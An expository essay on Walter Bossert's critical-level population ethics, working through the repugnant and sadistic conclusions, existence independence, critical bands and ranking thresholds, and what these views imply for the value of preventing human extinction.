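# What Walter Bossert's critical-level population ethics implies for longtermism and existential risk

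## What do Walter Bossert's critical-level principles say about adding people?

Critical-level utilitarianism is a family of views in population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people live. On these views, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a fixed level, which Walter Bossert and his co-authors set above the point where life becomes worth living. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed the family in 1984. Bossert, an economist at the University of Montreal, joined them in the 1990s, and the three wrote *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory, Welfare Economics, and Ethics* (2005). More recently he has worked with Susumu Cato of the University of Tokyo and Kohei Kamaga of Sophia University. Their work bears on human extinction because extinction would prevent a very large number of people from ever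 existing, and how bad that is depends partly on whether adding people makes the world better.

### Total utilitarianism and the repugnant conclusion

In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) rank complete histories of the universe using only the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. Welfare means how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. A neutral life, which has a welfare level of zero, is as good for that person as a life without any experiences. A life is worth living if its welfare is above zero and not worth living if it is below. The three economists deny that a person gains from coming into existence, since someone who never exists has no interests. Adding a happy person may still make the world better, but it does not benefit that person.

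Total utilitarianism ranks populations by their total welfare, so adding a life with welfare above zero always counts as an improvement. This leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, gives a small example that compares ten people at welfare 10 with 101 people at welfare 1. The totals are 100 and 101, so total utilitarianism ranks the larger population higher, even though its members are much worse off.

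### The critical level

Blackorby and Donaldson's remedy was to subtract a constant from each person's welfare before adding up. If a population has *n* members with welfare levels *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ, its value is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - \alpha),$$

where α is the critical level. This equals *n* times the gap between average welfare and α. A person added at exactly α changes nothing, a person added above it makes the population better, and a person added below it makes the population worse. Setting α to zero gives back total utilitarianism.

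Suppose one population has a single life at welfare level 5 and another has three lives at level 2. If the critical level α is 0, their values are 5 and 6, so the second population is better. If α is 4, their values are 1 and −6, because each of the three lives falls 2 short of the critical level. The ranking reverses once α exceeds one half.

A positive critical level α blocks the repugnant conclusion because each life between zero and α lowers the total value, so no number of such lives can be better than a population living above α. But those lives are still worth living, by the definition of the scale. Adding someone with a life worth living can therefore make the world worse, even if it harms nobody.

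Similar trade-offs reappear at welfare levels just above α. With α = 4, ten people at welfare 10 have a value of 60, and 601 people at 4.1 have a value of 60.1. Whether this is as bad as the original trade-off depends on how good a life at 4.1 is, which the formula doesn't specify. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that critical-level views cannot avoid certain repugnant conclusions even with a positive α.

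### Existence independence

Ranking populations by average welfare would also avoid the repugnant conclusion, without a critical level. Bossert and his co-authors reject it because it sometimes favours adding lives that are not worth living. If two people have welfare 6 and −14, the average is −4, so adding a third person at −2 counts as an improvement. A variant that switches to total welfare when the average is zero or below avoids this problem, but they reject it too, because it ranks one happy person above any number of people who are each very slightly less happy. Averaging also violates existence independence, a condition they consider very important: the ranking of two outcomes should not depend on the welfare, or even the existence, of people who are equally well off in both.

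They illustrate it with a parent at welfare 6 who has a disabled child. The parent can either spend resources on that child, who then reaches 5, or leave the child at 0 and have a second child, who reaches 6. Suppose the only other person who has ever lived is Euclid, who is long dead. If we rank the options by average welfare, the better choice depends on how well Euclid lived. If his life went moderately well, at 4, average welfare is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so helping the existing child is better. If his life was miserable, at −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having the second child is better.

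Under the critical-level formula Euclid adds the same amount to both sides and drops out. With α = 2 the family's values are 7 for one child and 6 for two, whoever else has lived. (Total utilitarianism also ignores Euclid, but it favours the second child, 12 to 11. Helping the first child comes out ahead only if α is above 1.)

In another of their cases, a group of humans leaves Earth, settles a planet around a distant star and loses all contact. If the colonists face a large decision that cannot affect anyone on Earth, it seems odd that they should need to know how many people live there. Requiring information about unaffected people is also impractical, because nobody has good data on the welfare of the long dead, or of people in the far future whom present choices do not affect.

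Existence independence implies that the critical level is the same for every population. Suppose that adding a person at welfare *c* to one population leaves it exactly as good as before. The original members are unaffected, so the comparison cannot depend on them, and the result would be the same if any other group took their place. Blackorby and colleagues combine existence independence with four basic assumptions: with the same people alive, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one; identities don't matter; small changes in welfare cause no jumps in the ranking of equal-sized populations; and every population has some critical level. The only rankings that satisfy all five conditions are critical-level ones, including variants that give extra weight to the worse off.

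The Euclid case is a good argument against averaging, but someone could accept it and still reject the full condition. A weaker condition would ignore how well the long dead lived but still count how many of them there were. The three economists concede that someone could defend the weaker condition by holding that the total number of people who ever live matters, but they prefer the full condition because of cases like the space colony.

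### The price of a positive critical level

The main problem with critical-level principles is that they imply adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius identified this problem in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) and called it the sadistic conclusion. If α is again 4, adding one person at −10 contributes −14, while adding five people at +1 contributes −3 each, for a total of −15. It is therefore better to add the one person whose life is not worth living than the five people whose lives are worth living.

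In general, adding *p* people at −*d* beats adding *q* people at a positive welfare *b* below α whenever

$$q > \frac{\alpha + d}{\alpha - b}\, p.$$

There is no limit on *d*. Outweighing a life at −100 takes 35 people at +1 instead of five, but some number is always enough.

Only α = 0 avoids the sadistic conclusion, and only a positive α avoids the repugnant one, so no critical-level principle avoids both. The 2005 book contains a much more general result. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, restate it: if a complete ranking compares equal-sized populations by total welfare, and meets a mild regularity condition weaker than assuming that every population has a critical level, it cannot avoid both conclusions. (Completeness matters here. Gustafsson (2019), in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*,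 notes that a relative of the view with a range of critical levels, which leaves some populations unranked, can avoid both.)

This may puzzle readers of the 2001 paper, in which the same three economists presented a complete ranking, called restricted critical-level utilitarianism, that supposedly avoids both conclusions. It uses the ordinary formula when average welfare is above α, ranks by average welfare when the average is between zero and α, and ranks by total welfare when the average is zero or below. The discrepancy comes from the definition of the sadistic conclusion. In 2001 they compared whole populations, one with everybody below zero and the other with everybody above it. Arrhenius's version, which most people now discuss, concerns additions to an existing population, and the restricted rule fails to avoid it. Suppose ten people are at 10 and α is 4. Adding one person at −1 leaves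 the average at 9, well above α. Adding a hundred people at +1 instead lowers the average to about 1.8, and the restricted rule ranks this outcome below the first. The rule also violates existence independence, which is a substantial loss.

Sakamoto's paper contains a short proof of a related impossibility. The proof starts with a population of excellent lives and assumes that adding one neutral life doesn't make things worse if everybody else's welfare rises enough to compensate. If the sadistic conclusion is false and the ranking has no sudden jumps, then once one neutral life is present, further neutral lives make no difference, so a million can be added. Sharing out the total welfare equally is no worse. An enormous population with welfare just above zero is therefore at least as good as the excellent one, which is essentially the repugnant conclusion.

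Sakamoto also constructs a complete ranking that avoids both conclusions by dropping the assumption about compensation. It does not compare equal-sized populations by total welfare, so it is consistent with the 2005 theorem. But under this ranking, adding one neutral life can outweigh a gain of any size to everyone else, and Sakamoto doesn't regard it as an acceptable solution. In 2022, Bossert and colleagues extended the impossibility to a wide class of rankings in which the value of an extra life depends on how many people there already are. Their theorem assumes that inequalities within an initial group stop mattering when a large enough population of equally well-off people joins it.

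### How bad is the sadistic conclusion?

Bossert, Blackorby and Donaldson accept the sadistic conclusion and keep existence independence. One of their reasons is that the ranking reverses only when enough lives at a low positive level are added, each of which is already a loss under the principle. With α = 4, for example, adding ten people at +1 is better than adding ten people at −10, and the order reverses only if the group at +1 grows to 47 or more. This is correct, but it will persuade only people who already agree that adding a life at +1 is a loss.

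They also point out that the comparison may never decide an actual choice. If some available outcome has average welfare above α, the best outcome has positive value, and the ranking of the bad outcomes doesn't affect what anyone should do. That is a better argument, but it depends on how well people will live and on the level of α. If average welfare is below α in every available outcome, the choice does depend on the uncomfortable comparisons.

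Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *Critical-Level Population Principles and the Repugnant Conclusion*, defend positive critical levels as an "ethically attractive" way out of the conflict. They argue that principles avoiding both the repugnant conclusion and a strong form of the sadistic one have "significant defects". Bossert returned to the conflict in "Anonymous welfarism, critical-level principles, and the repugnant and sadistic conclusions", a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022). Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, are a bit more reserved. They still credit positive critical levels with many attractive features but see no principle that one could reasonably call superior to the rest.

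Sreenivasan Subramanian, an economist formerly at the Madras Institute of Development Studies, goes further in defending the view. In the Journal Ethics, Economics and Common Goods (2023), he argues that the sadistic conclusion sounds worse than it is because "positive welfare" suggests something good. Someone who finds the repugnant conclusion repugnant already thinks that a vast population of barely worthwhile lives is a bad outcome so, on his argument, ranking a few miserable lives above it means judging one bad outcome less bad than another. He compares this to weighing average income against inequality, where a sensible person gives some weight to both rather than always putting one first.

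Subramanian suggests choosing the critical level α as a compromise between a low standard, at which a life is better than barely worth living, and a higher one, at which it is decent. If both kinds of error get equal weight, α is halfway between them. This helps with picking a number, but any positive α still yields the sadistic conclusion. His case is most convincing when the miserable lives are only slightly below zero and much less convincing when one of them is at −100. The formula treats both cases the same way.

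The other way to relieve the conflict is to stop trying to avoid the repugnant conclusion. J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer have suggested that it may be acceptable, and Sakamoto cites a 2021 paper by Stéphane Zuber and colleagues arguing that avoiding it should not be the main aim of the field. If they are right, the main reason for a positive α disappears, and existence independence is compatible with total utilitarianism. The case for the whole approach therefore depends heavily on how much weight the repugnant conclusion deserves.

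### What Bossert has written about extinction

Bossert's published work on population appears to say very little about longtermism or human extinction. *Population ethics with thresholds* and its companion, *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025), both appeared as working papers of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre whose researchers have done much of the philosophical work on longtermism. But the thresholds paper opens with shifting population trends, health care, education, reproductive rights and climate policy, and its companion opens with the difficulty of comparing states in which different people exist. The abstract of *Critical-level utilitarianism and the population-ethics dilemma* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) comes a little closer, since it lists environmental degradation and war among the things that affect who will live. None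 of these passages discusses the end of humanity, and none of the working papers since 2006 on RePEc's *Walter Bossert* page, a bibliography of his economics research, mentions extinction or longtermism in its title.

The 2001 paper still provides some of the groundwork. It covers histories running into the distant future, and its axioms rule out discounting the welfare of later generations merely because they come later. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, class critical-level views with total utilitarianism as additive, meaning that the value of a world is a sum of separate contributions. They hold that additive views support arguments from the astronomical number of possible future lives. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, asks what theories of population imply about whether humanity should continue.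 Where nobody has worked out a consequence for extinction, one can often derive it from Bossert's formula, but the result is an inference from his principles, not a position he has defended.

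## How does a positive critical level change the value of preventing extinction?

Compare two histories with the same past. In one, humanity dies out at some date. In the other it survives, and *N* more people eventually live, with average welfare *w*. Everyone who died before that date drops out of the comparison, just as Euclid did in the parent's choice. People alive at the time exist in both, but extinction usually cuts their lives short. If person *i* would have lifetime welfare *s*ᵢ with survival and *e*ᵢ with extinction, the critical-level value of survival, relative to extinction, is

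$$\sum_i \big[(s_i-\alpha)-(e_i-\alpha)\big] + N(w-\alpha) = L + N(w-\alpha),$$

where *L* is the total welfare that people already alive would lose. The critical level α cancels out of *L* because these people exist either way. Suppose α is 4 and somebody's whole life would come to only 3. If extinction ends that life early, at 1, the person loses 2, and the formula counts the loss in full. So a positive critical level gives no reason to welcome the deaths of people whose lives fall below it. It matters only for people who would not otherwise exist.

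Total utilitarianism values survival at *L* + *Nw*. The two views therefore differ only over the future part:

| Average future welfare *w* | Future part under total utilitarianism | Future part with α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10*N* | 6*N* |
| 5 | 5*N* | *N* |
| 4 | 4*N* | 0 |
| 3 | 3*N* | −*N* |

If average lifetime wellbeing is 10, a critical level of 4 reduces the value of the future to 60% of what total utilitarianism gives. If the average is 3, the future has negative value, which counts against preventing extinction, even though every life in that future may be worth living.

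How far *L* offsets this depends on the length of the future. If eight billion people would each lose 5 units of welfare, *L* is 4 × 10¹⁰. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of the future population, if humanity avoids a near-term catastrophe, is 10¹⁶ people. With α = 4 and *w* = 3, the future part is then −10¹⁶, about 250,000 times as large as *L*. Survival breaks even when *w* equals α − *L*/*N*, which here is only four millionths below the critical level. But if only ten billion more people would live, *L*/*N* is 4, and survival is better at any average above zero. Extinction can thus count as an improvement under a critical level only if the future is long, which is also when extinction is worst under total utilitarianism.

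With a long future, small differences in quality of life near α greatly change the value of survival. If 10¹⁶ people would live at 4.01, their lives add 10¹⁴ to that value, and if they would live at 3.99, they subtract the same amount. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, calls the general form of this problem Maximal Repugnance. Two lives can differ by only one gumdrop's worth of pleasure and one hangnail's worth of pain, with one just above the critical level and the other just below. Enough lives of the better kind are preferable to any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the worse kind are worse than any population of awful ones. Raising α makes the first result easier to accept but the second harder, since the lives just below the level are then clearly good for the people who live them. Total utilitarianism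 has the same sudden reversal at zero, but that is at least the point where lives stop being worth living.

The formula also subtracts α once per life, so a future's value depends on how many people share its total welfare. If 10¹⁶ people share 10¹⁷ units equally, each has 10, and with α = 4 their lives are worth 6 × 10¹⁶ in total. If twice as many people share the same 10¹⁷ units, each has 5 and the value falls to 2 × 10¹⁶. Total utilitarianism treats the two futures as equally good. Some defenders of positive critical levels regard this difference between the theories as an advantage of their view. As Mogensen explains, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson appeal to the value of unfragmented lives, and the philosopher John Broome appeals to the value of longevity.

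### Uncertainty about the future

Nobody knows *N* or *w*, and the obvious way of averaging over the possibilities gives the wrong answer. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is an equal chance of 10¹² people at welfare 10 and of 10¹⁶ people at welfare 3. The simple mean of the two welfare levels is 6.5, comfortably above a critical level of 4. But the expected value of the future part is

$$\tfrac12\,(10^{12}\times 6)+\tfrac12\,(10^{16}\times(-1)) \approx -5\times10^{15}.$$

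The right average weights each possible future by its probability times its population. Here it is about 3.0007, because nearly all the expected people live in the larger future. Total utilitarianism gives the same gamble an expected value of about +1.5 × 10¹⁶, so the two views differ on whether survival is good.

Leaving *L* aside, the larger future needs a probability of only about 0.06% to make the expected value negative. If the populations were swapped, with 10¹⁶ people at 10 and 10¹² at 3, the weighted average would be almost exactly 10 and the small mediocre future would hardly matter. Someone who accepts a positive critical level should therefore care mostly about how well people would live in the largest futures with a non-negligible chance of occurring. An estimate of how well a typical future would go is much less useful.

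### Survival against quality

People who want to improve the long-run future can try to make survival more likely, or try to make life better if humanity survives. Let *p* be the probability of survival, and assume that *w* is above α. Again leaving *L* aside, the expected value of the future is *pN*(*w* − α). Raising *p* by Δ*p* adds Δ*p* · *N*(*w* − α), while raising *w* by Δ*w* adds *pN*Δ*w*. The first is larger exactly when

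$$\frac{\Delta p}{p} > \frac{\Delta w}{w-\alpha}.$$

The size of the future cancels out because a larger population makes both efforts more valuable. A higher α shrinks the denominator on the right, which favours improving quality. As *w* falls towards α, the increase in *p* needed to match a given improvement in quality grows without limit. If *w* is below α, making survival more likely has negative value unless *L* is large enough to compensate.

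Thornley (2025), in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, imagines a donor who has £1 billion and believes there is a 10% chance of extinction this century. If humanity survives, 10¹⁶ people will live, with an expected average welfare of 10. The donor can give the money to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to prevent global catastrophes, and reduce the risk of extinction to 9.9%. Or the donor can give it to Emergent Ventures, a grant programme for ideas that might improve society, and raise that average to 10.01.

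Under total utilitarianism, the expected values are 9.01 × 10¹⁶ for the Nuclear Threat Initiative and 9.009 × 10¹⁶ for Emergent Ventures, so reducing the risk is slightly better. With α = 4, they are 5.406 × 10¹⁶ and 5.409 × 10¹⁶, and the order reverses. In the inequality, the proportional gain in survival is 0.001/0.9, or 1/900, which equals 0.01/(10 − α) when α is 1. Any critical level above 1 therefore changes the donor's choice.

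(Thornley's manuscript describes the reduced risk as 9.99%, but its arithmetic uses 9.9%, and the example works only with the larger reduction. At 9.99% the total-utilitarian value of the first donation would be 9.001 × 10¹⁶, and Emergent Ventures would win on both views.)

The close result depends on the numbers chosen, so the example does not show which donation a real donor should prefer. It also assumes that a grant can raise the *average* welfare of 10¹⁶ people, most of whom would live in the very distant future, and few projects plausibly have effects that last so long. The example does show that a positive critical level makes improvements to the future more valuable relative to survival, whatever the starting numbers.

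### Animals

The formula so far covers only people, but Mogensen's report on the value of human survival counts every being whose interests matter morally. Other animals could survive human extinction. An engineered pandemic, for instance, would probably spare distantly related species. If human survival changes the number of animals that ever live by *A*, and those animals have average welfare *a*, then applying the same critical level to them adds *A*(*a* − α) to the formula.

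This term is likely to be large. Many wild species produce huge numbers of offspring, almost all of which die young, and some writers conclude that most wild animals have lives not worth living. Mogensen considers the arguments far from conclusive, but notes that even if these lives are slightly positive, they presumably fall below any critical level high enough to block the repugnant conclusion. Adding them would then make the outcome worse. With a critical level of α = 4, preventing an animal life at welfare 0.1 is worth 3.9, so preventing two such lives is worth more than adding one human life at 10.

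Human civilisation has greatly reduced the number of wild animals. With a positive critical level, this is no longer much of an objection to humanity's continued existence, and may even count in its favour. A positive critical level also undermines an argument for preventing extinction. Some people hope that human technology will one day protect the biosphere from the brightening Sun, which could otherwise destroy it in roughly a billion years. But if most animal lives fall below the critical level, prolonging the biosphere makes the world worse.

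Farming has the opposite effect, since it adds animals. The United States produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007. If their welfare was close to zero (neutral), then with α = 4 they subtract about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ from total value, as much as six billion human lives at welfare 10 would add. Whether survival is good could therefore depend more on how many animals future people farm or displace than on how well those people live.

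Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson avoid these results by letting the critical level vary between species. They suggest a lower level for animals whose lives are less integrated over time, and a level of zero for species whose members live only in the present. But Mogensen points out that this brings back a form of the repugnant conclusion. If the level for ants is zero, then for any population of excellent human lives, some larger population of ants with lives barely worth living is better. A defender could answer that the original objection concerned human lives. That reply seems weak to anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant because it sacrifices excellent lives, since the same lives are lost in both cases.

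Animals also affect how averaging views treat extinction. Suppose *B* individuals, with average welfare *b*, will have existed regardless. Adding *N* people at average welfare *w* changes the overall average by *N*(*w* − *b*)/(*B* + *N*). When *B* is very large, this is roughly proportional to *N*(*w* − *b*), so averaging works almost exactly like a critical-level view with a critical level of *b*. Tarsney and Thomas find that, under averaging, avoiding an existential catastrophe has positive value when future generations would be better off than this background population. Most animals that have lived on Earth were wild. If their average welfare was negative and they are representative of the background, the effective critical level is below zero, and each future person counts for more than under total utilitarianism.

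### When does a new life begin?

The critical-level formula counts the full value of an extra year for somebody already alive, but subtracts α when the same year belongs to a new life. Its results therefore depend on where one life ends and another begins. Thornley (2025) argues that this dependence gives us reason to move towards total utilitarianism, and so to put more effort into preventing extinction.

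His opening case involves an imaginary machine, the LifeTransformer, which replaces part of a man, Emile, with the cells and psychological features of an invented person, Leah. At setting 0 nothing changes, and at setting 1,000 the machine replaces his whole brain and body. Suppose Emile has a wellbeing of 5 from his life before he enters, and whoever comes out has a wellbeing of 4 from the life that follows. If this is all one life, its value with α = 4 is 9 − 4 = 5. If it is two lives, their total value is (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1. If Emile had never entered the machine, a life with a wellbeing of 8 would have had a value of 4, and a life with a wellbeing of 6 would have had a value of 2. So if there is a sharp boundary between one life and two, replacing a few more cells at that boundary takes the outcome from better than a life at 8 to worse than a life at 6. Under total utilitarianism,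 the outcome's value is 9 whether it contains one life or two.

A defender of critical levels can say that we should expect the drop, because the difference between one life and two matters a great deal. But Thornley thinks that if a few severed synapses and missing memories can end a life, it is less plausible that this difference matters so much.

Another reply is that the welfare of a life is not the sum of the welfare of its parts. But to remove every drop with α = 4, a life made by joining any two stretches would need exactly 4 less welfare than the two stretches combined. Each new moment would then add 4 less than it was worth on its own, so anyone whose next moment was worth less than 4 would be better off dying immediately. Lowering α shrinks the drop, but only α = 0 eliminates it.

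The most promising reply makes the subtraction gradual. Setting 1 might subtract 0.004, setting 2 might subtract 0.008, and so on up to 4. The size of the subtraction could depend on how psychologically connected the person who leaves is to the person who entered. If we were unsure where a sharp boundary lay, the *expected* value would also change gradually, but the underlying value would still jump. The gradual subtraction handles the LifeTransformer well but creates a different problem.

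Suppose a future scientist can create either a duplicate of Tutankhamun, whose time alive would be worth 9, or a new person, whose life would be worth 10. With a critical level of 4, the new life contributes 10 − 4 = 6. The duplicate contributes 9 minus a discount that depends on how far he continues the pharaoh's life, so creating him is better if the discount is below 3. The scientist may therefore need to study Tutankhamun's memories and desires before choosing. Defenders of critical-level views have long held that one of the main attractions of these views is that they don't require this kind of research into the distant past.

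Existence independence still formally holds, because if the duplicate continues Tutankhamun's life, then Tutankhamun is one of the people the choice affects. Defenders can add that reviving a dead person is better than creating a stranger. Thornley replies that the ranking could still depend on something as trivial as whether Tutankhamun liked honey. This could happen even if both stretches of life contained only mild, uniform pleasure and the duplicate had no unfinished projects to complete.

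Thornley thinks a better response is to treat lives like fires. Once a fire goes out, lighting another in the same place does not bring back the original, however similar the two are. If lives also require continuity in space and time, Tutankhamun's ended for good more than three thousand years ago, and any duplicate is a new person. In one version of this account, the test is whether enough of the same brain keeps functioning. This version could also explain the drop in the LifeTransformer, since at some setting Emile's capacity for consciousness would not survive.

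But this account has odd results for lives with brief interruptions. Imagine a wonderful life worth 100 in which the person's brain and body blink out of existence for an instant 49 times. On the fire account, these are 50 separate lives. If each is worth 2, their combined value with α = 4 is 50 × (2 − 4) = −100. With enough blinks or enough such people, the outcome is worse than any given population of awful lives, though the blinks may make no difference to how anything feels. One possible compromise is that lives survive short gaps but not long ones. That would handle both the Tutankhamun case and the blinking lives, but it needs a limit on how long a gap can be, and it doesn't help when one life divides into two.

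In Thornley's case of division, surgeons split a woman's brain and place each half in a replica of her body. Both resulting people share her psychology, and her stream of consciousness continues without a break in each. If the formula subtracts the critical level α for either person, or half of α for each, the deduction is at least 4 per split. Suppose the new people each live a pleasant stretch worth 1 and then split in turn. Each split adds 2 and subtracts at least 4, so enough of these pleasant stretches are worse than any population of awful lives.

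If the formula subtracts nothing for splitting, the repugnant conclusion returns in a new form. With α = 4, an undivided life at 10 has a value of 6. A life that immediately divides into a thousand branches, each worth 0.011, has a total welfare of 11 and a value of 7. Multiplying both cases makes a vast population of barely worthwhile branches better than a population of wonderful lives. Thornley thinks defenders will choose this option, but it removes much of the reason for having a positive critical level.

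Nobody can carry out these cases with current technology, but Thornley argues that they break no known law of nature, and cites experiments on patients with a severed corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, as evidence that consciousness can divide. Similar cases would be routine in some imagined futures. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy run by emulated minds, which are software copies of scanned human brains. "Spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours to complete a single task, would do most of the work. Mogensen argues that such brief lives would fall below any critical level that blocks the repugnant conclusion, which makes Hanson's future a moral catastrophe on the critical-level view.

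That verdict depends on how we count lives. Suppose an emulated person has a life worth 10 and makes a thousand spurs, each worth 0.01. If every spur is a new life, the value with α = 4 is 6 − 3,990 = −3,984. If spurs are branches of the original life, we subtract α only once and the value is 16. Running a copy on separate hardware may not preserve the continuity that the divided brain has, so counting each spur as a new life could be correct. But a defender of critical levels who expects a future like Hanson's cannot say whether it is worth reaching without settling how to count spurs.

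Thornley's arguments are stronger against people who adopt a positive α only to avoid the repugnant conclusion than against people who think it matters in itself whether welfare belongs to one long life or many short ones, since the latter already expect the boundaries of lives to affect value. Rejecting critical levels also doesn't commit someone to total utilitarianism. In his 2022 paper, Thornley proposed an alternative, the Imprecise Exchange Rates View, on which there is often no exact amount of a good that makes up for a given amount of a bad, so some lives and some populations are non-comparable. Someone who gives up critical levels for that view should put more weight on survival only where the comparison with extinction has a definite answer.

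## What if some comparisons between survival and extinction have no answer?

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson developed their own version of non-comparability long before Thornley proposed his. Their 1996 paper, *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, replaced the single critical level with an interval, partly in response to John Broome's argument that any fixed level would be either too low or too high. They conceded that requiring one exact level may be too demanding.

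Their rule, which they later named critical-band utilitarianism, still ranks populations of the same size by total welfare. When sizes differ, one population is at least as good as another only if its critical-level value is at least as high for every critical level in the band. If the levels disagree, the two populations are non-comparable. With a band from 0 to 8, adding a person at welfare level 10 makes the world better, and adding one at −1 makes it worse. Adding a person at 6 makes the world neither better nor worse, but it doesn't leave it equally good either. If it did, adding a person at 6.1 instead would be an improvement, which it isn't, because 6.1 is also inside the band.

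In their 2025 paper on critical sets, Bossert and colleagues distinguish this rule from the critical range, which ranks one population above another of a different size only if it is better, rather than just at least as good, at every critical level in the interval. The two rules differ only at the endpoints. For example, adding a life at exactly 8 is an improvement under a band from 0 to 8, but leaves the populations unranked under a range that includes 8.

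A band weakens the objections from the LifeTransformer and the blinking lives but doesn't remove them. In Thornley's version, where the band runs from 0 to 4, replacing a few more of Emile's cells changes the outcome from better than a life at 8 to non-comparable with a life at 6. A large enough number of wonderful but blinking lives is no longer worse than a population of awful lives, but it isn't better either.

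### Choosing between unranked outcomes

If survival and extinction are unranked, the ranking doesn't make either choice a mistake. Blackorby and colleagues suggest choosing any option that is not worse than another available option, but they point out that this rule can lead to bad outcomes when choices are made in sequence. Suppose a government can secure a future in which 10¹⁶ people live at 7, or it can leave open a later choice between extinction and the same future at 6. With a band from 0 to 8, extinction is unranked against both futures. The rule allows the government to leave the choice open, since that could lead to extinction, and no available option is better than extinction. But the government may then choose the future at 6, which is definitely worse than the future at 7 it could have secured.

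A decision-maker can prevent the mistake by picking one level in the band and using it throughout, but the ranking of survival against extinction then depends on an arbitrary choice.

### Ranking thresholds

In *Population ethics with thresholds*, Bossert and colleagues propose a more general rule. It keeps a single critical level α but requires a margin of victory. If *V* is critical-level value and *k* is the difference in size between populations *X* and *Y*, then *X* is at least as good as *Y* only if

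$$V(X)-V(Y)\;\ge\; h(k).$$

The function *h* gives the ranking threshold for each difference in size, and *h*(0) is zero, so populations of equal size are always comparable. (For some size differences, the rule may require *X* to exceed the margin rather than just reach it.)

Survival adds *N* people and has a critical-level value of *L* + *N*(*w* − α) relative to extinction. Setting *L* aside, survival is better than extinction if *w* is above α + *h*(*N*)/*N*, worse if *w* is below α − *h*(*N*)/*N*, and unranked if *w* is in between. The width of this unranked range therefore depends on the margin per additional person, *h*(*N*)/*N*.

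With a proportional threshold, *h*(*k*) = β*k*, the margin per person is always β. This reproduces the critical band from α − β to α + β. Requiring the larger population to be better by β for each extra person is the same as using α + β, the highest critical level in the band. With a constant threshold, *h*(*k*) = δ for every positive *k*, the margin per person shrinks as the number of extra people grows.

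If α = 4, *N* = 10¹⁶, β = 4 and δ = 10¹², the proportional threshold leaves futures with average wellbeing between 0 and 8 unranked against extinction. The constant threshold leaves them unranked only if their average is between 3.9999 and 4.0001.

| Average future welfare *w* | *N*(*w* − α) | Survival with *h*(*k*) = 4*k* | Survival with *h*(*k*) = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | better | better |
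| 6 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | unranked | better |
| 3 | −10¹⁶ | unranked | worse |
| −1 | −5 × 10¹⁶ | worse | worse |

A margin of 10¹² equals the critical-level value of about 170 billion lives at welfare 10. It is tiny per person here only because the future population is so large. If only ten billion more people would live, the margin would be 100 per person, and nearly every realistic future would be unranked against extinction.

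Constant thresholds also behave strangely when the populations are almost the same size. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce the welfare of eight billion people by 5 units each, a total of 4 × 10¹⁰. If the same number of people would ever live either way, avoiding it is clearly better. But if avoiding it also led to one extra birth, the required margin would rise from zero to 10¹², and the two outcomes would be unranked, even if the extra person would have a wonderful life. With the proportional threshold, one extra birth raises the margin only to 4. A constant threshold makes some sense if the difficulty is in telling two large totals apart. But if we are unsure how to value each additional life, that difficulty recurs with every person, and a proportional threshold fits better.

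Other thresholds are possible, such as *h*(*k*) = √*k*, but for very long futures they all come close to one of two patterns. The reason is transitivity. If *X* beats *Y* by just enough and *Y* beats *Z* by just enough, *X* must also beat *Z*, so the margin for a combined difference in size cannot exceed the sum of the separate margins:

$$h(k+k')\le h(k)+h(k').$$

Any large *N* consists of many blocks of size *k* plus a remainder smaller than *k*. The remainder's margin becomes negligible when divided by *N*, so for large enough *N*, *h*(*N*)/*N* is at most slightly above *h*(*k*)/*k*. Because this holds for every *k*, the margin per person approaches a limit ℓ, the greatest number it never falls below. The mathematician Michael Fekete proved this in 1923. If ℓ is zero, as it is for constant thresholds and for √*k*, the view treats a very long future almost as ordinary critical-level utilitarianism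 does. If ℓ is positive, the view behaves almost like one with a critical band from α − ℓ to α + ℓ.

### The sadistic and repugnant conclusions again

Incomplete rankings can avoid both conclusions, and the 2025 paper gives conditions for each. By its Theorem 6, a threshold view avoids the sadistic conclusion exactly when *h*(*k*) is at least |α|*k* for every *k*. To see why, let α be positive, and compare adding *p* people just below zero with adding a larger number *q* just above zero. The first addition contributes about −α*p* and the second about −α*q*, so the first total is higher by about α(*q* − *p*). The view can therefore rank the first addition as better unless the margin it requires, *h*(*q* − *p*), is at least α(*q* − *p*).

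The proportional threshold with β = 4 just meets the condition when α = 4. The constant threshold fails it, because under that threshold adding one person at −10 is better than adding more than about 330 billion people at +1.

Under this condition, if α is positive, extinction is better than survival only if −*L* − *N*(*w* − α) is at least *h*(*N*), which is at least α*N*. This requires *Nw* to be at most −*L*. So if *L* is not negative, a view that avoids the sadistic conclusion never ranks extinction above a future with positive average welfare. This removes the most alarming result of a positive critical level, that a long future of lives worth living can be worse than no future.

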